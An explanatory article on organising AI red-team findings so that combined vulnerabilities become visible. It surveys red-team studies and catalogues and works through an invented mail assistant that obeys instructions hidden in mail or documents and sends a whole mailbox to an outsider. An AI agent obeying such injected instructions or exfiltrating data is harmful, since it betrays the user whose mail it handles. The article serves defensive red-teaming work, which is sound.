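# Grouping red-team findings by how vulnerabilities combine

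## Why a list of red-team findings is not enough

Red teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its faults before others do. The US military used the term as early as the 1960s, for exercises in which a red team acted as the Soviet Union and a blue team as the United States. Computer security specialists adopted the practice, and developers of artificial intelligence (AI) followed. A US executive order of 2023 described AI red teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system", mostly done by dedicated teams using an attacker's methods. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), called that description strikingly vague because it doesn't specify which faults a team should look for, who should be on the team or what should be done with the results. The practice has spread nonetheless. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus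 on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) counts it as a pillar of AI risk assessment, but notes that red teams sometimes miss vulnerabilities.

The target is usually a language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text how to respond to the text it receives (the prompt). Companies rarely offer a model by itself. They filter its input and output, add standing instructions, and often connect it to tools such as a web browser or an email account. An AI system that takes actions through tools as well as producing text is called an agent.

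Jailbreaks and prompt injections are two common kinds of attack. In a jailbreak, the person typing gets a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in content that the model will later read, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them as if they came from its user. This attacker may never use the system directly. An injection can spoil the answer of a model that only writes text, but it can also make an agent take actions, so the severity of the flaw depends on which tools the agent has.

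In an early red-teaming exercise at Anthropic, described in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues asked 324 crowdworkers to hold open-ended conversations with an AI assistant and make it behave badly, keeping to one topic per attack. After each conversation, workers rated their own success from 0 to 4. The exercise produced 38,961 attacks, about 80% of them from some 50 workers. The researchers then plotted the attacks so that similar texts lay close together, and labelled the clusters by theme. A developer can use such a map to learn which subjects cause trouble. But because each attack was recorded as a single conversation on a single topic, the collection gives little indication of whether two attacks would do more damage if the same person used both.

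A finding is one recorded result of red teaming, with its evidence. A vulnerability is a property of the system that an attacker can use to cause harm, alone or with other vulnerabilities. People use the words interchangeably, but the difference matters when counting. *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024), a discussion paper from Ofcom, Britain's online-safety regulator, gives the example of testers who discover that deliberately misspelled prompts get past a chatbot's content filter. If the testers collected forty harmful outputs this way, they would have forty findings but perhaps only one vulnerability, a filter that depends on spelling. Ofcom suggests that the firm could respond by updating its list of prohibited prompts. That would block the spellings the testers tried, but other misspellings would presumably still get through.

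A single finding can also depend on several vulnerabilities. An agent that leaks a file must have accepted an instruction from the wrong person, had access to the file and had some means of sending it. In their 2024 list of questions for planners of red-team exercises, Feffer and colleagues separate vulnerabilities from findings, asking beforehand which vulnerability the team is looking for and afterwards what documentation the findings produced. Some teams also make this distinction in their records. Microsoft's team, for example, notes the weakness separately from its impact.

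### Rates and severity

Red teams used to report mainly in words, but now they often report numbers. The most common is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which an attack achieves its stated aim. A person, a simple text-matching program or another AI model judges whether each attempt succeeded.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, asked when two such rates can sensibly be compared. Suppose one jailbreak method succeeds 65% of the time and another 40%. The first did better in those trials, but we can conclude that it is the better method only if the two rates estimate quantities worth comparing and both estimates are accurate. Their analogy is a medical trial that compares two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one, a comparison that no sample size could make valid.

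An attack's success rate depends on how many attempts are counted. If attempts are independent, an attack that works in 20% of single attempts works at least once in ten attempts about 89% of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁰). A report could give either figure as the attack's "success rate".

A success rate also doesn't measure how much each success matters. Teams use severity for that, rating how serious a vulnerability is on a stated scale. Severity ratings have been hard to collect. Ganguli and colleagues asked their crowdworkers how harmful each response was and how easily someone could act on it, but saw no clear signal in the answers and left them out of the results. According to Ofcom, the safety firm ActiveFence grades outputs on a five-point scale, which distinguishes a model that refuses a dangerous request from one that fails to recognise it and replies with nonsense. This is more informative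 than "safe" or "unsafe", but teams still need to judge separately what would happen if an attacker obtained the reply.

### How teams report and use their results

A 2024 survey by Feffer and colleagues examined 104 research papers and six red-teaming exercises, five on models from Anthropic, DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI and one at the hacker convention DEF CON. All six exercises found problematic behaviour, but the organisers published examples of it in only three, and only Anthropic's crowdworker study released its full set of attacks. There was reason to withhold some details, since publishing a working attack can help other attackers. But there was no common standard for disclosure, and developers often gave no specifics of their fixes, so outsiders had trouble telling whether the fixes worked. None of the six exercises led to a decision to withhold the model. The survey relies on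 public documents, and Feffer and colleagues acknowledge that firms may do more in private.

Ofcom, which interviewed experts and firms, found that OpenAI had limited the release of Voice Engine, a tool that creates synthetic speech, after small tests showed a high risk of misuse. But its interviewees also said that firms struggle to add safeguards after a red-teaming exercise, and that some skip this step because they are eager to launch. How far a firm goes depends on how severe and likely the harm is. One expert said that firms are less inclined to act on a vulnerability that took lengthy prompting to expose, such as more than 20 exchanges, because ordinary users do not behave that way. But a patient attacker does, so a firm that applies this rule of thumb will tend to discount harms that take several steps.

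The attack success rates in red-team reports can also depend on the instructions given to testers. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 exercises and methods and found that these instructions differ along thirteen dimensions, including length, choice of risk and whether they define the harm. Some teams publish their instructions in full, some withhold them to prevent misuse, and some mention red teaming without describing the instructions. The researchers then ran about 22,500 automated attacks on five models, varying the instructions but keeping the attacking model and method the same. Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included worked examples and 14.4% when they did not. The success rate was 15.1% when the instructions explicitly defined the harm and 18.7% when they did not.

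The examples and definitions came with the five templates the team started from, so other features of those templates may explain some of the gap. A single AI judge scored all the responses. The team concludes that a success rate reported without its instructions is "uninterpretable". That is a strong word, but a difference of seven percentage points is enough to reorder many lists.

Office politics also shape the list. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who do red teaming or closely related work. Eleven described testing that began only after the software was built, when a serious finding means expensive rework, and two recalled bosses who wanted the defending blue team to win. One interviewee worked on a social media platform's comment-writing bot in a team of four, each responsible for a separate set of forbidden keywords. They met to coordinate,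 but only about their assigned keywords, with no broader goal to discuss. In such a team, nobody is responsible for a problem that falls between two people's lists. The interviews show how this arrangement can arise without anyone choosing it, but they can't establish how common it is, since they cover only one country and more than half the interviewees had under a year's experience.

Recommendations for improving red teaming mostly concern follow-through. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) asks organisations to track the issues they identify, rank them by risk, fix them and check that the fixes cause no new problems. It calls red teaming without these steps "merely a performative exercise". *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) adds that AI red teams often lack explicit mechanisms of accountability to the organisation they test, which security teams in other fields have long had. These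 recommendations are sensible, but a team could follow all of them while still treating each finding separately.

Ofcom notes that models that seem to withstand particular attacks "often fail when faced with a combination of multiple techniques", but it gives no figures. In its worked example, an imaginary firm calculates an overall success rate, as well as one for each type of harmful content and each attack technique. A breakdown by single technique would not reveal two techniques that work only when combined.

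### A mail assistant with five findings

In this invented example, a company gives its staff an AI agent that reads, sorts and answers their mail. A red team tests the agent and delivers five findings, listed here in order of rate. All the figures are made up.

| Finding | What the testers recorded | Rate | Share of what |
|---|---|---|---|
| F3 | It can read the whole mailbox | 100% | All trials |
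| F4 | Once instructed, it sends data to an outside address without asking for confirmation | 50% | Trials in which it has already accepted the instruction |
| F5 | It answers rudely when provoked | 30% | Trials in which a tester provoked it |
| F1 | It obeys instructions hidden in incoming mail | 20% | Trials with such a mail |
| F2 | It obeys instructions hidden in shared documents | 10% | Trials with such a document |

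Ranked by rate alone, rudeness (F5) comes above both kinds of prompt injection (F1 and F2). This ranking is doubtful because the five percentages are shares of different things, as the last column shows. Comparing them raises the same problem as comparing the two-year and three-year survival rates. F3 is more a standing permission than an attack, and F4 starts from a point that an outside attacker would first have to reach.

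Ranking F3 and F4 at the top of the list doesn't ensure that they get fixed, because a manager who reviews the findings one at a time could dismiss both. F3 looks like intended behavior, since a mail assistant has to read mail. F4 looks like nothing more than a missing confirmation box, since a mail assistant is supposed to send material to outside addresses when told to. If the manager strikes both off, the most urgent finding left on the list is about rudeness.

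An outsider can combine several of these findings to steal an employee's private mail. The outsider hides instructions in an email to the employee or in a shared document (F1 or F2). The assistant obeys them, draws on the whole mailbox (F3), and sends what it finds to the outsider's address (F4). The finding about rudeness plays no part in this attack. No line of the table records the leak, although it is the worst thing this assistant can do.

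A severity column would not help much if the manager still rated each finding separately. Reading the mailbox is harmless while only the employee gives the assistant instructions. Obeying a stranger does limited damage if the assistant has access to nothing valuable and cannot send anything out. The manager could reasonably give each part of the leak a low rating and still rate F5 higher, because F5 at least embarrasses the company on its own.

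An experienced tester would spot this leak at once in a list of five findings. But if the list has several hundred, collected by people who each covered a different share of the risks, nobody may ever consider the relevant three together.

The company's list does not show which findings belong together, or whether F1 and F2 are two vulnerabilities or one that an attacker can reach by two routes. It also does not show how strongly the findings interact, because the testers measured F1 and F4 in separate trials. An assistant that has just obeyed a hidden instruction might send data more often than 50% of the time, or less often. The company also has a limited budget, and the list does not show which combination to test first or which fix to make first.

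## Sorting findings into categories and recurring elements

A team that wants more from its findings than a ranked list usually begins by sorting them. It can sort by technique (what the attacker did), by weakness (the flaw that let the attack work), by component (the part of the system that has the flaw) or by harm (what came of it). Each choice puts different findings next to each other. The mail assistant's five findings would come out roughly like this:

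| Finding | Technique | Weakness | Component | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1: obeys hidden instructions in mail | Prompt injection | Treats content as commands | Mail reader | None recorded |
| F2: obeys hidden instructions in documents | Prompt injection | Treats content as commands | Document reader | None recorded |
| F3: can read the whole mailbox | None (a permission) | Very wide access | Mailbox connection | None recorded |
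| F4: sends data out without confirmation | None (a missing check) | No confirmation step | Sending tool | Data sent outside |
| F5: answers rudely | Provocation | Poor training in tone | Language model | Offence |

Sorting by technique or by weakness puts F1 and F2 together, which helps because one fix might address both. But F1, F3 and F4, which together let an outsider steal private mail, don't share a group in any column. Sorting by harm would group them only if someone had recorded the theft, but nobody did, because no single test produced it. This problem is general because categories group similar findings, and the parts of a combination tend to differ, since each contributes something the others lack.

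### Microsoft's fields

Microsoft's AI red team uses all of these ways of sorting and gives each its own field. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes the scheme and applies it to five case studies, including one of an application that used generative AI to process video.

The system field names the product under test, here the whole application, including its ordinary software. The actor is the person the red team imitates, in this case a hostile user. It could also be someone who means no harm, like the distressed person seeking help from a chatbot in another case study. The next fields describe the attack's tactics (the stages), techniques (the method at each stage) and procedure (the steps needed to reproduce it). In the video case, the testers scanned the services behind the application and exploited a public-facing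 one to gain privileges an outside user shouldn't have.

The team entered the weakness as server-side request forgery, a well-known software flaw that lets an outsider make a server send requests on their behalf. An outdated video-processing component had introduced the flaw. In the last field, impact, the team entered unauthorised privileges.

This record preserves the stages of the attack in order, so a reader can recognise a chain, but it is less informative about what the attack depended on. The developers updated the faulty component and moved it into an isolated environment from which it could not reach network resources. The second measure indicates that the attack needed the component's access to internal resources as well as the flaw, but the weakness field lists only the flaw. If the component had been isolated from the start, an attacker would presumably have achieved much less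 with the same flaw.

Bullwinkel and colleagues explain that, in this scheme, one attack may use several techniques, exploit several weaknesses and cause several impacts. They also found that the most effective attacks often combine tactics against more than one weakness. But if a record lists two weaknesses side by side, a reader can't tell whether the attacker needed both or could have used either. Developers need to know this to plan repairs, because fixing one weakness is enough to stop the attack if it needed both, but they must fix both if either would do.

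Entries in the weakness field also vary in how clearly they point to a fix. In three of the five case studies, the entry is insufficient or improper safety training. These cases involve a model that reads harmful instructions off an image, a model that runs automated phone scams, and a chatbot that talks to people in distress. Grouping findings by weakness would put all three together, but one fix probably wouldn't work for all of them. The entry for the video application, by contrast, points almost directly to its fix. Bullwinkel and colleagues explain the difference by noting that traditional security flaws are usually reproducible and explainable, whereas testers have little insight into why a prompt got a harmful response from a model or which other prompts would work too.

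Teams tend to give the actor field too little attention. A combination is a threat only if one person, or a group working together, can use all of its parts. Anyone who can email the company can attempt F1, but F5 requires someone who talks to the assistant directly. Without the actor field, a team could spend time on combinations that nobody could carry out.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also advise red teams to start with the impact and work backwards to the routes an attacker might take, which is how one builds an attack tree. For the mail assistant, the team would start from "private mail leaves the company" and ask what would have to be true for that to happen. This leads quite quickly to F3 and F4, even though neither looks alarming in a list.

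### The public catalogues

Where it can, Microsoft's team names techniques using two catalogues maintained by MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation. The one for AI, ATLAS, groups the techniques attackers use against AI systems under tactics, which are the attacker's goals at each stage. It also holds mitigations and case studies. According to *MITRE ATLAS explained*, by the security vendor Vectra AI, ATLAS had 16 tactics and 84 techniques in November 2025, and it has kept growing. In *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, Cunningham and Dotter (2026) report that a project with industry partners contributed more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies. The project finished a phase of work with the April 2026 updates. MITRE now updates ATLAS every month, so a team that labels findings with its categories should note the version,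 or last year's labels may not match this year's.

Because tactics are stages, an ATLAS label roughly shows where in an attack a finding belongs, but not which techniques make others possible. The case studies come closer, since each maps a whole attack to the techniques it involved, but MITRE's own analysts needed a further step to find the links. *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026) describes their work on incidents involving OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can act without continuous human oversight. The analysts mapped the incidents to ATLAS techniques, drew the flow of the attacks, and used both to deduce the "chokepoint techniques" on which attackers relied. Counting labels could have shown which techniques were common, but attackers may not depend on a technique just because it is common.

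ATLAS also grades the evidence behind each technique. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) defines "feasible" as shown to work in a research or academic setting. These grades help a team decide which techniques to take seriously. But each grade covers a single technique, so two techniques with strong evidence may never have been tried together.

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, publishes ranked top-ten lists of security risks. The current list for applications built on language models appeared on August 4, 2026. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* gives the risks in order as prompt injection, disclosure of sensitive information, excessive agency, supply chain risks, poisoned data or models, unbounded use of resources, misinformation, exposure of hidden context, weaknesses in vectors and embeddings, and improper output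 handling. The OWASP GenAI Security Project (2025) released a separate top ten for agents in December 2025.

The ten categories for language models mix different kinds of things. Prompt injection is a technique, misinformation is a harm, improper output handling is a weakness, and the supply chain is a collection of components. The theft of mail therefore belongs in at least three categories. It starts with a prompt injection, depends on excessive agency (the assistant has more freedom to act than it needs), and ends with the disclosure of sensitive information. Two careful testers who had to choose one category could easily file the same attack differently. If they could choose several, the overlap would help, because the three labels together outline the attack fairly well.

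Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* explains that each entry on the list describes a risk, with attack scenarios and mitigations. In a statement quoted by the security firm ReversingLabs, OWASP says the guide maps its risks to ATLAS and to the list for agents, among others. These mappings help a reader match different names for similar risks across catalogues, but they don't record whether one risk enables another.

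A team also should not adopt OWASP's ranking as its own. Practitioners put prompt injection first for the third time running, although Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* describes the number of recorded incidents as relatively low. They may well be right, but they were judging language-model applications in general, not this company's mail assistant.

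The most elaborate of these catalogues is the *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025), which sorts attacks into 19 objectives, 40 techniques and 112 subtechniques, and adds 25 categories of harmful content. Each technique belongs to exactly one objective. This makes counting easy, but Chang and colleagues acknowledge that many techniques serve several objectives or form one step in a longer attack. For example, they file detection evasion under supply chain compromise, though they say it can help an attacker with nearly every other objective. A reader who saw only the label would think of tampered software packages and miss the main concern, that evasion makes other attacks harder to notice.

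The Cisco team does recommend testing techniques in combination with content categories, for instance by checking whether various jailbreak methods can produce each type of harmful content. This would show which techniques produce which harms, but not how techniques combine with each other. Chang and colleagues also compare their framework with four others on seven dimensions, including content safety and supply chain coverage, and give it full marks on each, but none of these dimensions concerns how one technique enables another.

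Below subtechniques, the framework has a fourth level, procedures, for the exact steps and tools of an attack. Chang and colleagues place "required conditions, configurations, or dependencies" at this level. They don't catalogue procedures, because there are too many and they change too fast. That is reasonable for a public document, but it means each red team has to record the preconditions of its own findings.

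RAND, a US research institute, sorts vulnerabilities by system component. *A Structured Approach to Identifying and Characterizing AI Vulnerabilities* (Alhajjar, Romanosky and colleagues, July 2026) covers generative AI from the training data through the model's internal layers to the user interfaces, and identifies 31 classes of vulnerability. Sorting by component suits engineers, who are usually responsible for particular components and can see where risks cluster. The RAND team judges that vulnerabilities in training data present the greatest overall risk. It also names the context window (the text a model can take into account at one time) and systems that fetch documents for the model as major points of exposure.

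According to Alhajjar and colleagues, many AI vulnerabilities can be only partly patched, so developers must manage them with safeguards such as monitoring and limits on what the system may do. This is a good reason to record links as well as components. If the mail assistant's developers can't fully stop it from obeying hidden instructions, they have to block the attack somewhere else, so they need to know what else the attacker depends on. A vulnerability can also begin in one component and do damage in another. Poisoned training data, for example, can create a weakness that affects the model's behaviour long after deployment. An engineer who filed this under training data would identify the origin correctly but might overlook the interface through which an attacker exploits it.

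### Several labels per finding

A team can attach several labels to a finding under any of these catalogues, but many tracking sheets have a single "category" column. A study at Sapienza University of Rome gives some idea of how much information this loses.

For *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025), Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues recruited 48 participants from a master's course and gave each a two-hour session to attack Minerva-7B, a small language model trained on Italian and English. The nine tasks included eliciting gender bias and getting the model to reveal a hidden word. The participants produced 1,364 conversations, of which 185 succeeded. The researchers labelled the conversations by hand, using a scheme designed to capture combinations of techniques. Their taxonomy has seven families of technique, among them impersonation, persuasion and obfuscation. They added a category for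 conversations with no technique and another for attacks that relied on ready-made triggers from automated methods.

The totals for these nine categories add up to 2,457, or about 1.8 per conversation. If the researchers had allowed only one label per conversation, they would have lost 1,093 labels, about 44% of the total. Some techniques would have lost more labels than others. Participants used role play in combined attacks 331 times, but they used no technique alone more than 51 times. An annotator limited to one label would have had to decide repeatedly whether role play was the attack itself or only the way it was presented.

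Still, a conversation with several labels isn't evidence that combining techniques helped. The successful conversations had 330 category labels between them, again about 1.8 each, so at the level of families they were no more varied than the failures. Giarrusso and colleagues report that one pair of techniques was the most effective, with 6 successes in 20 conversations. But one technique in that pair succeeded in 31.1% of the combined attacks in which it appeared, so the other doesn't seem to have added much. Twenty conversations are too few to settle this, and the participants chose their own techniques for tasks that varied a good deal in difficulty. The labels do show which techniques occurred together, which a single label per conversation would not.

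Labelling by hand takes time, and the Sapienza team tested whether a model could help. The team gave GPT-5 the text of 91 successful conversations, without the target's final reply, and asked it to name the techniques. On average, GPT-5 found 22% of the families the human annotators marked, and 26% when its instructions included the taxonomy. Newer models may do better. A team that automates its labelling should still check a sample by hand, because a missed label can make a combined attack look like a simple one.

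### Merging duplicates by cause

A richer set of labels does not remove duplicates, which automated testing produces in large numbers. In *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026) used an AI agent built by their company, Dreadnode, to test Meta's Llama Scout model. The agent pursued 68 harmful goals with three automated attack methods and five ways of presenting the request, including leaving it unchanged. In about three hours, it carried out 674 attacks and recorded 573 findings, 232 of them critical.

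Dheekonda and colleagues report 573 findings for Llama Scout and describe each finding as representing "a specific vulnerability or safety failure", but these can't all be separate flaws. The agent tried each goal about ten times on average, in different guises, and recorded more than eight findings per goal, many of which probably share a cause.

Even as a count of failures, 573 looks too high. The attacks ended in 401 full jailbreaks, 20 cases of partial compliance and 253 refusals. Full and partial successes add up to 421, exactly the number of findings rated medium or higher, so the other 152 findings, all rated low, appear to be refusals. This might also explain the reported success rate of 85%, since 573 is 85% of the 674 attacks, whereas full jailbreaks make up only 59.5%. The rate could instead refer to goals, because 58 of 68 would also round to 85%. The rates for the three attack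 methods, all 96% or higher, can't be shares of attacks that ended in a jailbreak either. The platform lets people review and reclassify findings, and recalculates the totals when they do. Anyone who used the totals without such a review would probably be counting refusals as vulnerabilities.

Duplicates cause particular trouble when a team starts looking at combinations. A set of 573 findings yields 163,878 pairs, and a great many of these would pair a flaw with itself. Keeping one finding per goal leaves 68 findings and 2,278 pairs, while a dozen distinct causes yield only 66 pairs. Duplicates also distort counts of how often a weakness appears. If an automated tool tries one weakness in fifty variations, that weakness will look like a choke point when it merely has the most records.

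Merging findings by goal, though easy, would be a mistake, because two findings with the same goal can have different causes and one cause can produce failures on many goals. In the Llama Scout test, requests that the agent left unchanged succeeded 80% of the time, which Dheekonda and colleagues take as a sign of fundamental gaps in the model's safety training. If they are right, that one cause could account for a large share of the findings, and disguising the requests may have contributed little.

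To test whether two findings share a cause, a team can fix one and run the other attack again. If that attack now fails too, the two probably share a cause, unless the fix was so broad that it would have stopped almost any attack. A fix can also be too narrow to reveal a shared cause. If the firm in Ofcom's example blocked misspelled prompts one by one, each misspelling would look like a separate vulnerability. Until a fix exists, the team has to guess at causes and mark them as guesses.

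The records from the Llama Scout test would be of limited help with this. They contain a severity rating, a score, the prompt and response, the attack method, a link to the full conversation and labels from catalogues such as OWASP's and ATLAS, but no field for the cause. The platform assigns the catalogue labels automatically from the type of goal and the attack method, so two findings with different causes can receive identical labels.

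For the mail assistant, the test would compare F1 and F2. If retraining the model to ignore instructions in anything it retrieves stops both attacks, then F1 and F2 are one vulnerability with two routes to it, and they should count once. But if the company filters incoming mail instead, F1 disappears and F2 is as bad as before. The merged entry should therefore list both routes, because some fixes will close only one.

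### What a record needs

A team that hopes to combine its findings later needs to record some things that it could do without in a simple list. The most important are the preconditions, meaning what must already be true before an attacker can use the vulnerability, and the gain, meaning what the attacker has afterwards that they lacked before. When the gain from one finding matches a precondition of another, the two may belong to the same chain. The record should also name the component and give the rate together with the number of trials. Here are the mail assistant's findings again, with trial numbers as fictional as the rates:

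| Finding | Preconditions | Gain | Component | Successes and trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | Attacker can send the employee mail | Assistant follows attacker's instructions | Mail reader | 40 of 200 |
| F2 | Attacker can edit a shared document | Assistant follows attacker's instructions | Document reader | 5 of 50 |
| F3 | Assistant follows attacker's instructions | Attacker can make use of private mail | Mailbox connection | 20 of 20 |
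| F4 | Assistant follows attacker's instructions | Attacker can have data sent outside | Sending tool | 10 of 20 |
| F5 | User provokes the assistant | A rude reply | Language model | 30 of 100 |

These fields would let someone who had never thought about stolen mail find the connection with a simple text search, because the gain from F1 and F2 is the precondition of F3 and F4. F5 matches nothing. The search works only if everyone uses the same words. If one tester writes "follows attacker's instructions" and another writes "goal hijacking", the search will miss the link. The public catalogues may be most useful as a source of common vocabulary, with the team adding the links itself.

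The component field shows which findings a single engineering change might affect, and it distinguishes F1 from F2 when their gains are identical. The rate has to be listed with its denominator because F4's 50% covers only trials in which the assistant had already accepted the instruction.

A success rate is less certain when it comes from fewer trials. F4 succeeded in 10 of 20 trials, so the 95% confidence interval for its true rate is about 30% to 70%. F1 succeeded in 40 of 200 trials, which gives a narrower interval of about 15% to 26%. Percentages alone would hide this difference in a report, and any estimate for a chain that includes F4 will also be uncertain.

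### Learning the elements from data

All of these schemes rely on categories written by people. An algorithm can instead search a large collection of attacks for recurring elements. *Adversarial Déjà Vu* (Dabas, Huynh and colleagues, 2026), presented at the machine learning conference ICLR, used this approach to test the hypothesis that new jailbreaks are largely recombinations of skills from earlier ones. A reliable way to learn categories would be useful well beyond this hypothesis, because automated testing tools often use grids of human-chosen categories to guide testing.

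*Adversarial Déjà Vu* draws on 32 papers about jailbreaks, published between November 2022 and November 2024. An automated pipeline took harmful requests paired with their jailbreak versions and extracted the skills that turned one into the other, such as passing off a request as academic research. This produced 16,901 skills, many of them near-duplicates, according to the paper's 2025 project page.

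Dictionary learning, the method the team used to compress them, operates on numbers. A program therefore has to convert each skill's description into an embedding, a long list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The algorithm then looks for a much smaller set of basic patterns from which it can rebuild all the embeddings approximately. In its textbook form, the problem is to minimise

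$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} \left( \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert x_i - D\alpha_i \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert \alpha_i \rVert_1 \right)$$

over $D$ and all the $\alpha_i$. Here $x_i$ is the embedding of skill $i$, and $N$ is the number of skills. $D$ is the dictionary, a table whose columns are the basic patterns, or primitives. The list $\alpha_i$ contains the weights that say how much of each primitive goes into skill $i$, so $D\alpha_i$ is the reconstruction.

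The first term measures the reconstruction error, and the second adds up the absolute sizes of the weights. Penalising the weights pushes most of them to exactly zero, so each skill is "sparse", meaning a mixture of only a few primitives. The number $\lambda$ sets how much the second term counts relative to the first, so a higher value gives simpler mixtures but a worse fit. The method also limits the length of the columns of $D$, since otherwise the algorithm could shrink the penalty by making the primitives very large and the weights very small. Versions of the method differ in their penalty and constraints, but they share this trade-off between simplicity and fit.

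In the resulting dictionary, a skill might be the sum of 0.6 of one primitive, 0.3 of another and 0.2 of a third (these weights are invented). The primitives start as columns of numbers, so the team had language models write readable names and descriptions for them.

The project page lists about 397 primitives in the dictionary and a compression ratio of about 35 to 1. Those figures don't quite agree, because 16,901 skills divided by 397 primitives is about 43. The team may have built the dictionary only from attacks that predate August 15, 2024, while the 16,901 skills come from the whole collection. A ratio of 35 to 1 would mean about 13,900 earlier skills. Either way, the dictionary has hundreds of entries, many more than the number of techniques in any of the public catalogues.

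The cutoff date makes this a test of the hypothesis. For attacks published after it, the team kept the dictionary fixed and solved only for the weights, to see whether old primitives could account for new skills. On average, a new skill needed only about five to seven primitives. The team's scores for how well the matched primitives explained the new skills rose as the dictionary drew on more of the earlier attacks, then levelled off at about 4.3 to 4.4, apparently out of 5. Dabas and colleagues interpret the levelling off as a sign that later attacks contain less and less that is new.

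They then used the dictionary for defence. Their training method, Adversarial Skill Compositional Training (ASCoT), rewrites harmful requests using mixtures of primitives and trains the model to handle the results safely. This is meant to prepare the model for combinations that weren't in its training, whereas ordinary adversarial training uses a collection of known attacks. They tested ASCoT on two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Zephyr-7B. Both gave fewer harmful responses to unseen attacks, including attacks spread over several turns, without refusing many more harmless requests. On most families of attack, an open model trained this way did better than o4-mini, a 2025 reasoning model from OpenAI, with a similar rate of unnecessary refusals.

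Dabas and colleagues report that covering more skills in training mattered, beyond the effect of adding more data. They also found that defending against complex attacks required training on deeper combinations of skills. So a developer who takes a list of findings and trains a model to resist each trick separately may still leave it open to two of them used together.

Good reconstruction can't by itself show whether new attacks really are recombinations or only have similar descriptions, because it operates on descriptions. An automated pipeline that has labeled one attack "academic framing" is likely to use similar words for the next one that mentions a university, even if the two attacks succeeded for different reasons. Reconstruction also depends on how abstract the elements are. A primitive like "changes the appearance of the request" would fit a great deal of obfuscation, old and new,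 and with enough elements that general, one could reconstruct nearly anything.

It is also odd that a single skill needs five to seven primitives if they are supposed to be basic tricks, since a skill is already only one piece of an attack. An attacker who passes off a request as research, for example, presumably doesn't perform six separate tricks to do it. The weights show where the skill's description sits among other descriptions, but they don't show the order of steps or which steps the attack could do without. The levelling off might reflect dwindling novelty, but a scoring method that rarely gives top marks would produce the same curve.

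A simple control would be to apply the same dictionary to descriptions of something else, such as sales techniques or ordinary advice on writing prompts. If the reconstructions were just as good, the method would have captured how language models describe persuasion in general. A stricter experiment would test behaviour by composing a new prompt from the primitives that the method assigns to a later attack, then checking whether the prompt defeats the same models as the original attack and stops working after the same fixes.

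The training results are better evidence for the hypothesis because they concern how models behave. If later attacks worked by entirely new means, training on mixtures of old skills shouldn't have helped much against them. The training could also have helped simply by making the models more likely to refuse any elaborate request. The low rate of unnecessary refusals is evidence against that explanation, though how strong depends on how elaborate the harmless test requests were. Many published jailbreaks probably do reuse earlier methods, as one would expect when researchers read one another's work, but how many is still unclear.

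A red team could already use such a dictionary to find possible duplicates. Findings with nearly the same weights are good candidates for a common cause, which the team can check by fixing one and rerunning the other. But the dictionary covers only what attackers put into their prompts. It might help explain how an outsider gets the mail assistant to accept an instruction (F1). The theft also requires the assistant's access to the whole mailbox (F3) and its missing confirmation step (F4), which aren't attacker skills and so wouldn't appear in a dictionary of jailbreaks, however many papers went into it.

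## Conditions that are dangerous only together

An outsider who wants the employee's mail needs F3 and either F1 or F2. Being needed together and being able to replace one another are two of at least six ways vulnerabilities can relate.

| Relation | Example from the mail assistant | What happens if the company fixes only one |
|---|---|---|
| Jointly required | F3 and F4: the thief needs access to the mail and a way to send it out | The theft stops |
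| Required in order | F1, then F4: the assistant accepts the instruction before it sends anything | The theft stops, unless the attacker is already past the step that the company fixed |
| Interchangeable | F1 and F2: a hidden instruction can arrive by mail or in a document | The theft continues by the other route |
| One makes the other easier | If the assistant always read the newest mail first, it would come across F1's hidden instruction more often | Fixing the reading habit makes the theft rarer |
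| One blocks the other | If the assistant crashed on long messages, it would never obey an instruction that needed a long message | Fixing the crash makes the theft possible |
| Shared cause | F1 and F2, if both arise because the model treats content as commands | Fixing the cause closes both routes |

Two findings can be related in several of these ways at once. F1 and F2 are interchangeable for the attacker whether or not they share a cause. A joint vulnerability consists only of conditions that the harm requires. How much one technique strengthens another is a separate question, answered by measuring interaction effects.

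These relations can also determine whether a firm counts a finding as a vulnerability. Microsoft (2025) counts a prompt injection as a vulnerability only when it has a security impact, such as leaked data or an action the user did not intend. The company reasons that all text in a prompt is there to influence the output, so influence alone proves little. This policy is defensible, but under it a team might close F1 as harmless while the assistant has no way to send anything out. If the company later adds a sending tool, someone has to remember to reopen F1.

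### The removal test

A set of conditions forms a joint vulnerability for a given harm if the harm occurs when all of them are present and stops when a tester removes any one of them. For the mail assistant, the tester would first check that the theft works with F1, F3 and F4 all present, then repeat the attack three times, once without the hidden instruction in the mail, once without access to the mailbox and once with the sending tool switched off. Rudeness and theft do not form a joint vulnerability, because removing either leaves the other unchanged.

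Interchangeable routes can mislead the tester. If F1 and F2 both start open, the outsider can still steal the mail after the tester removes either one. A hasty team could conclude that neither kind of injection matters. To avoid this, the tester has to close the alternative routes before removing anything.

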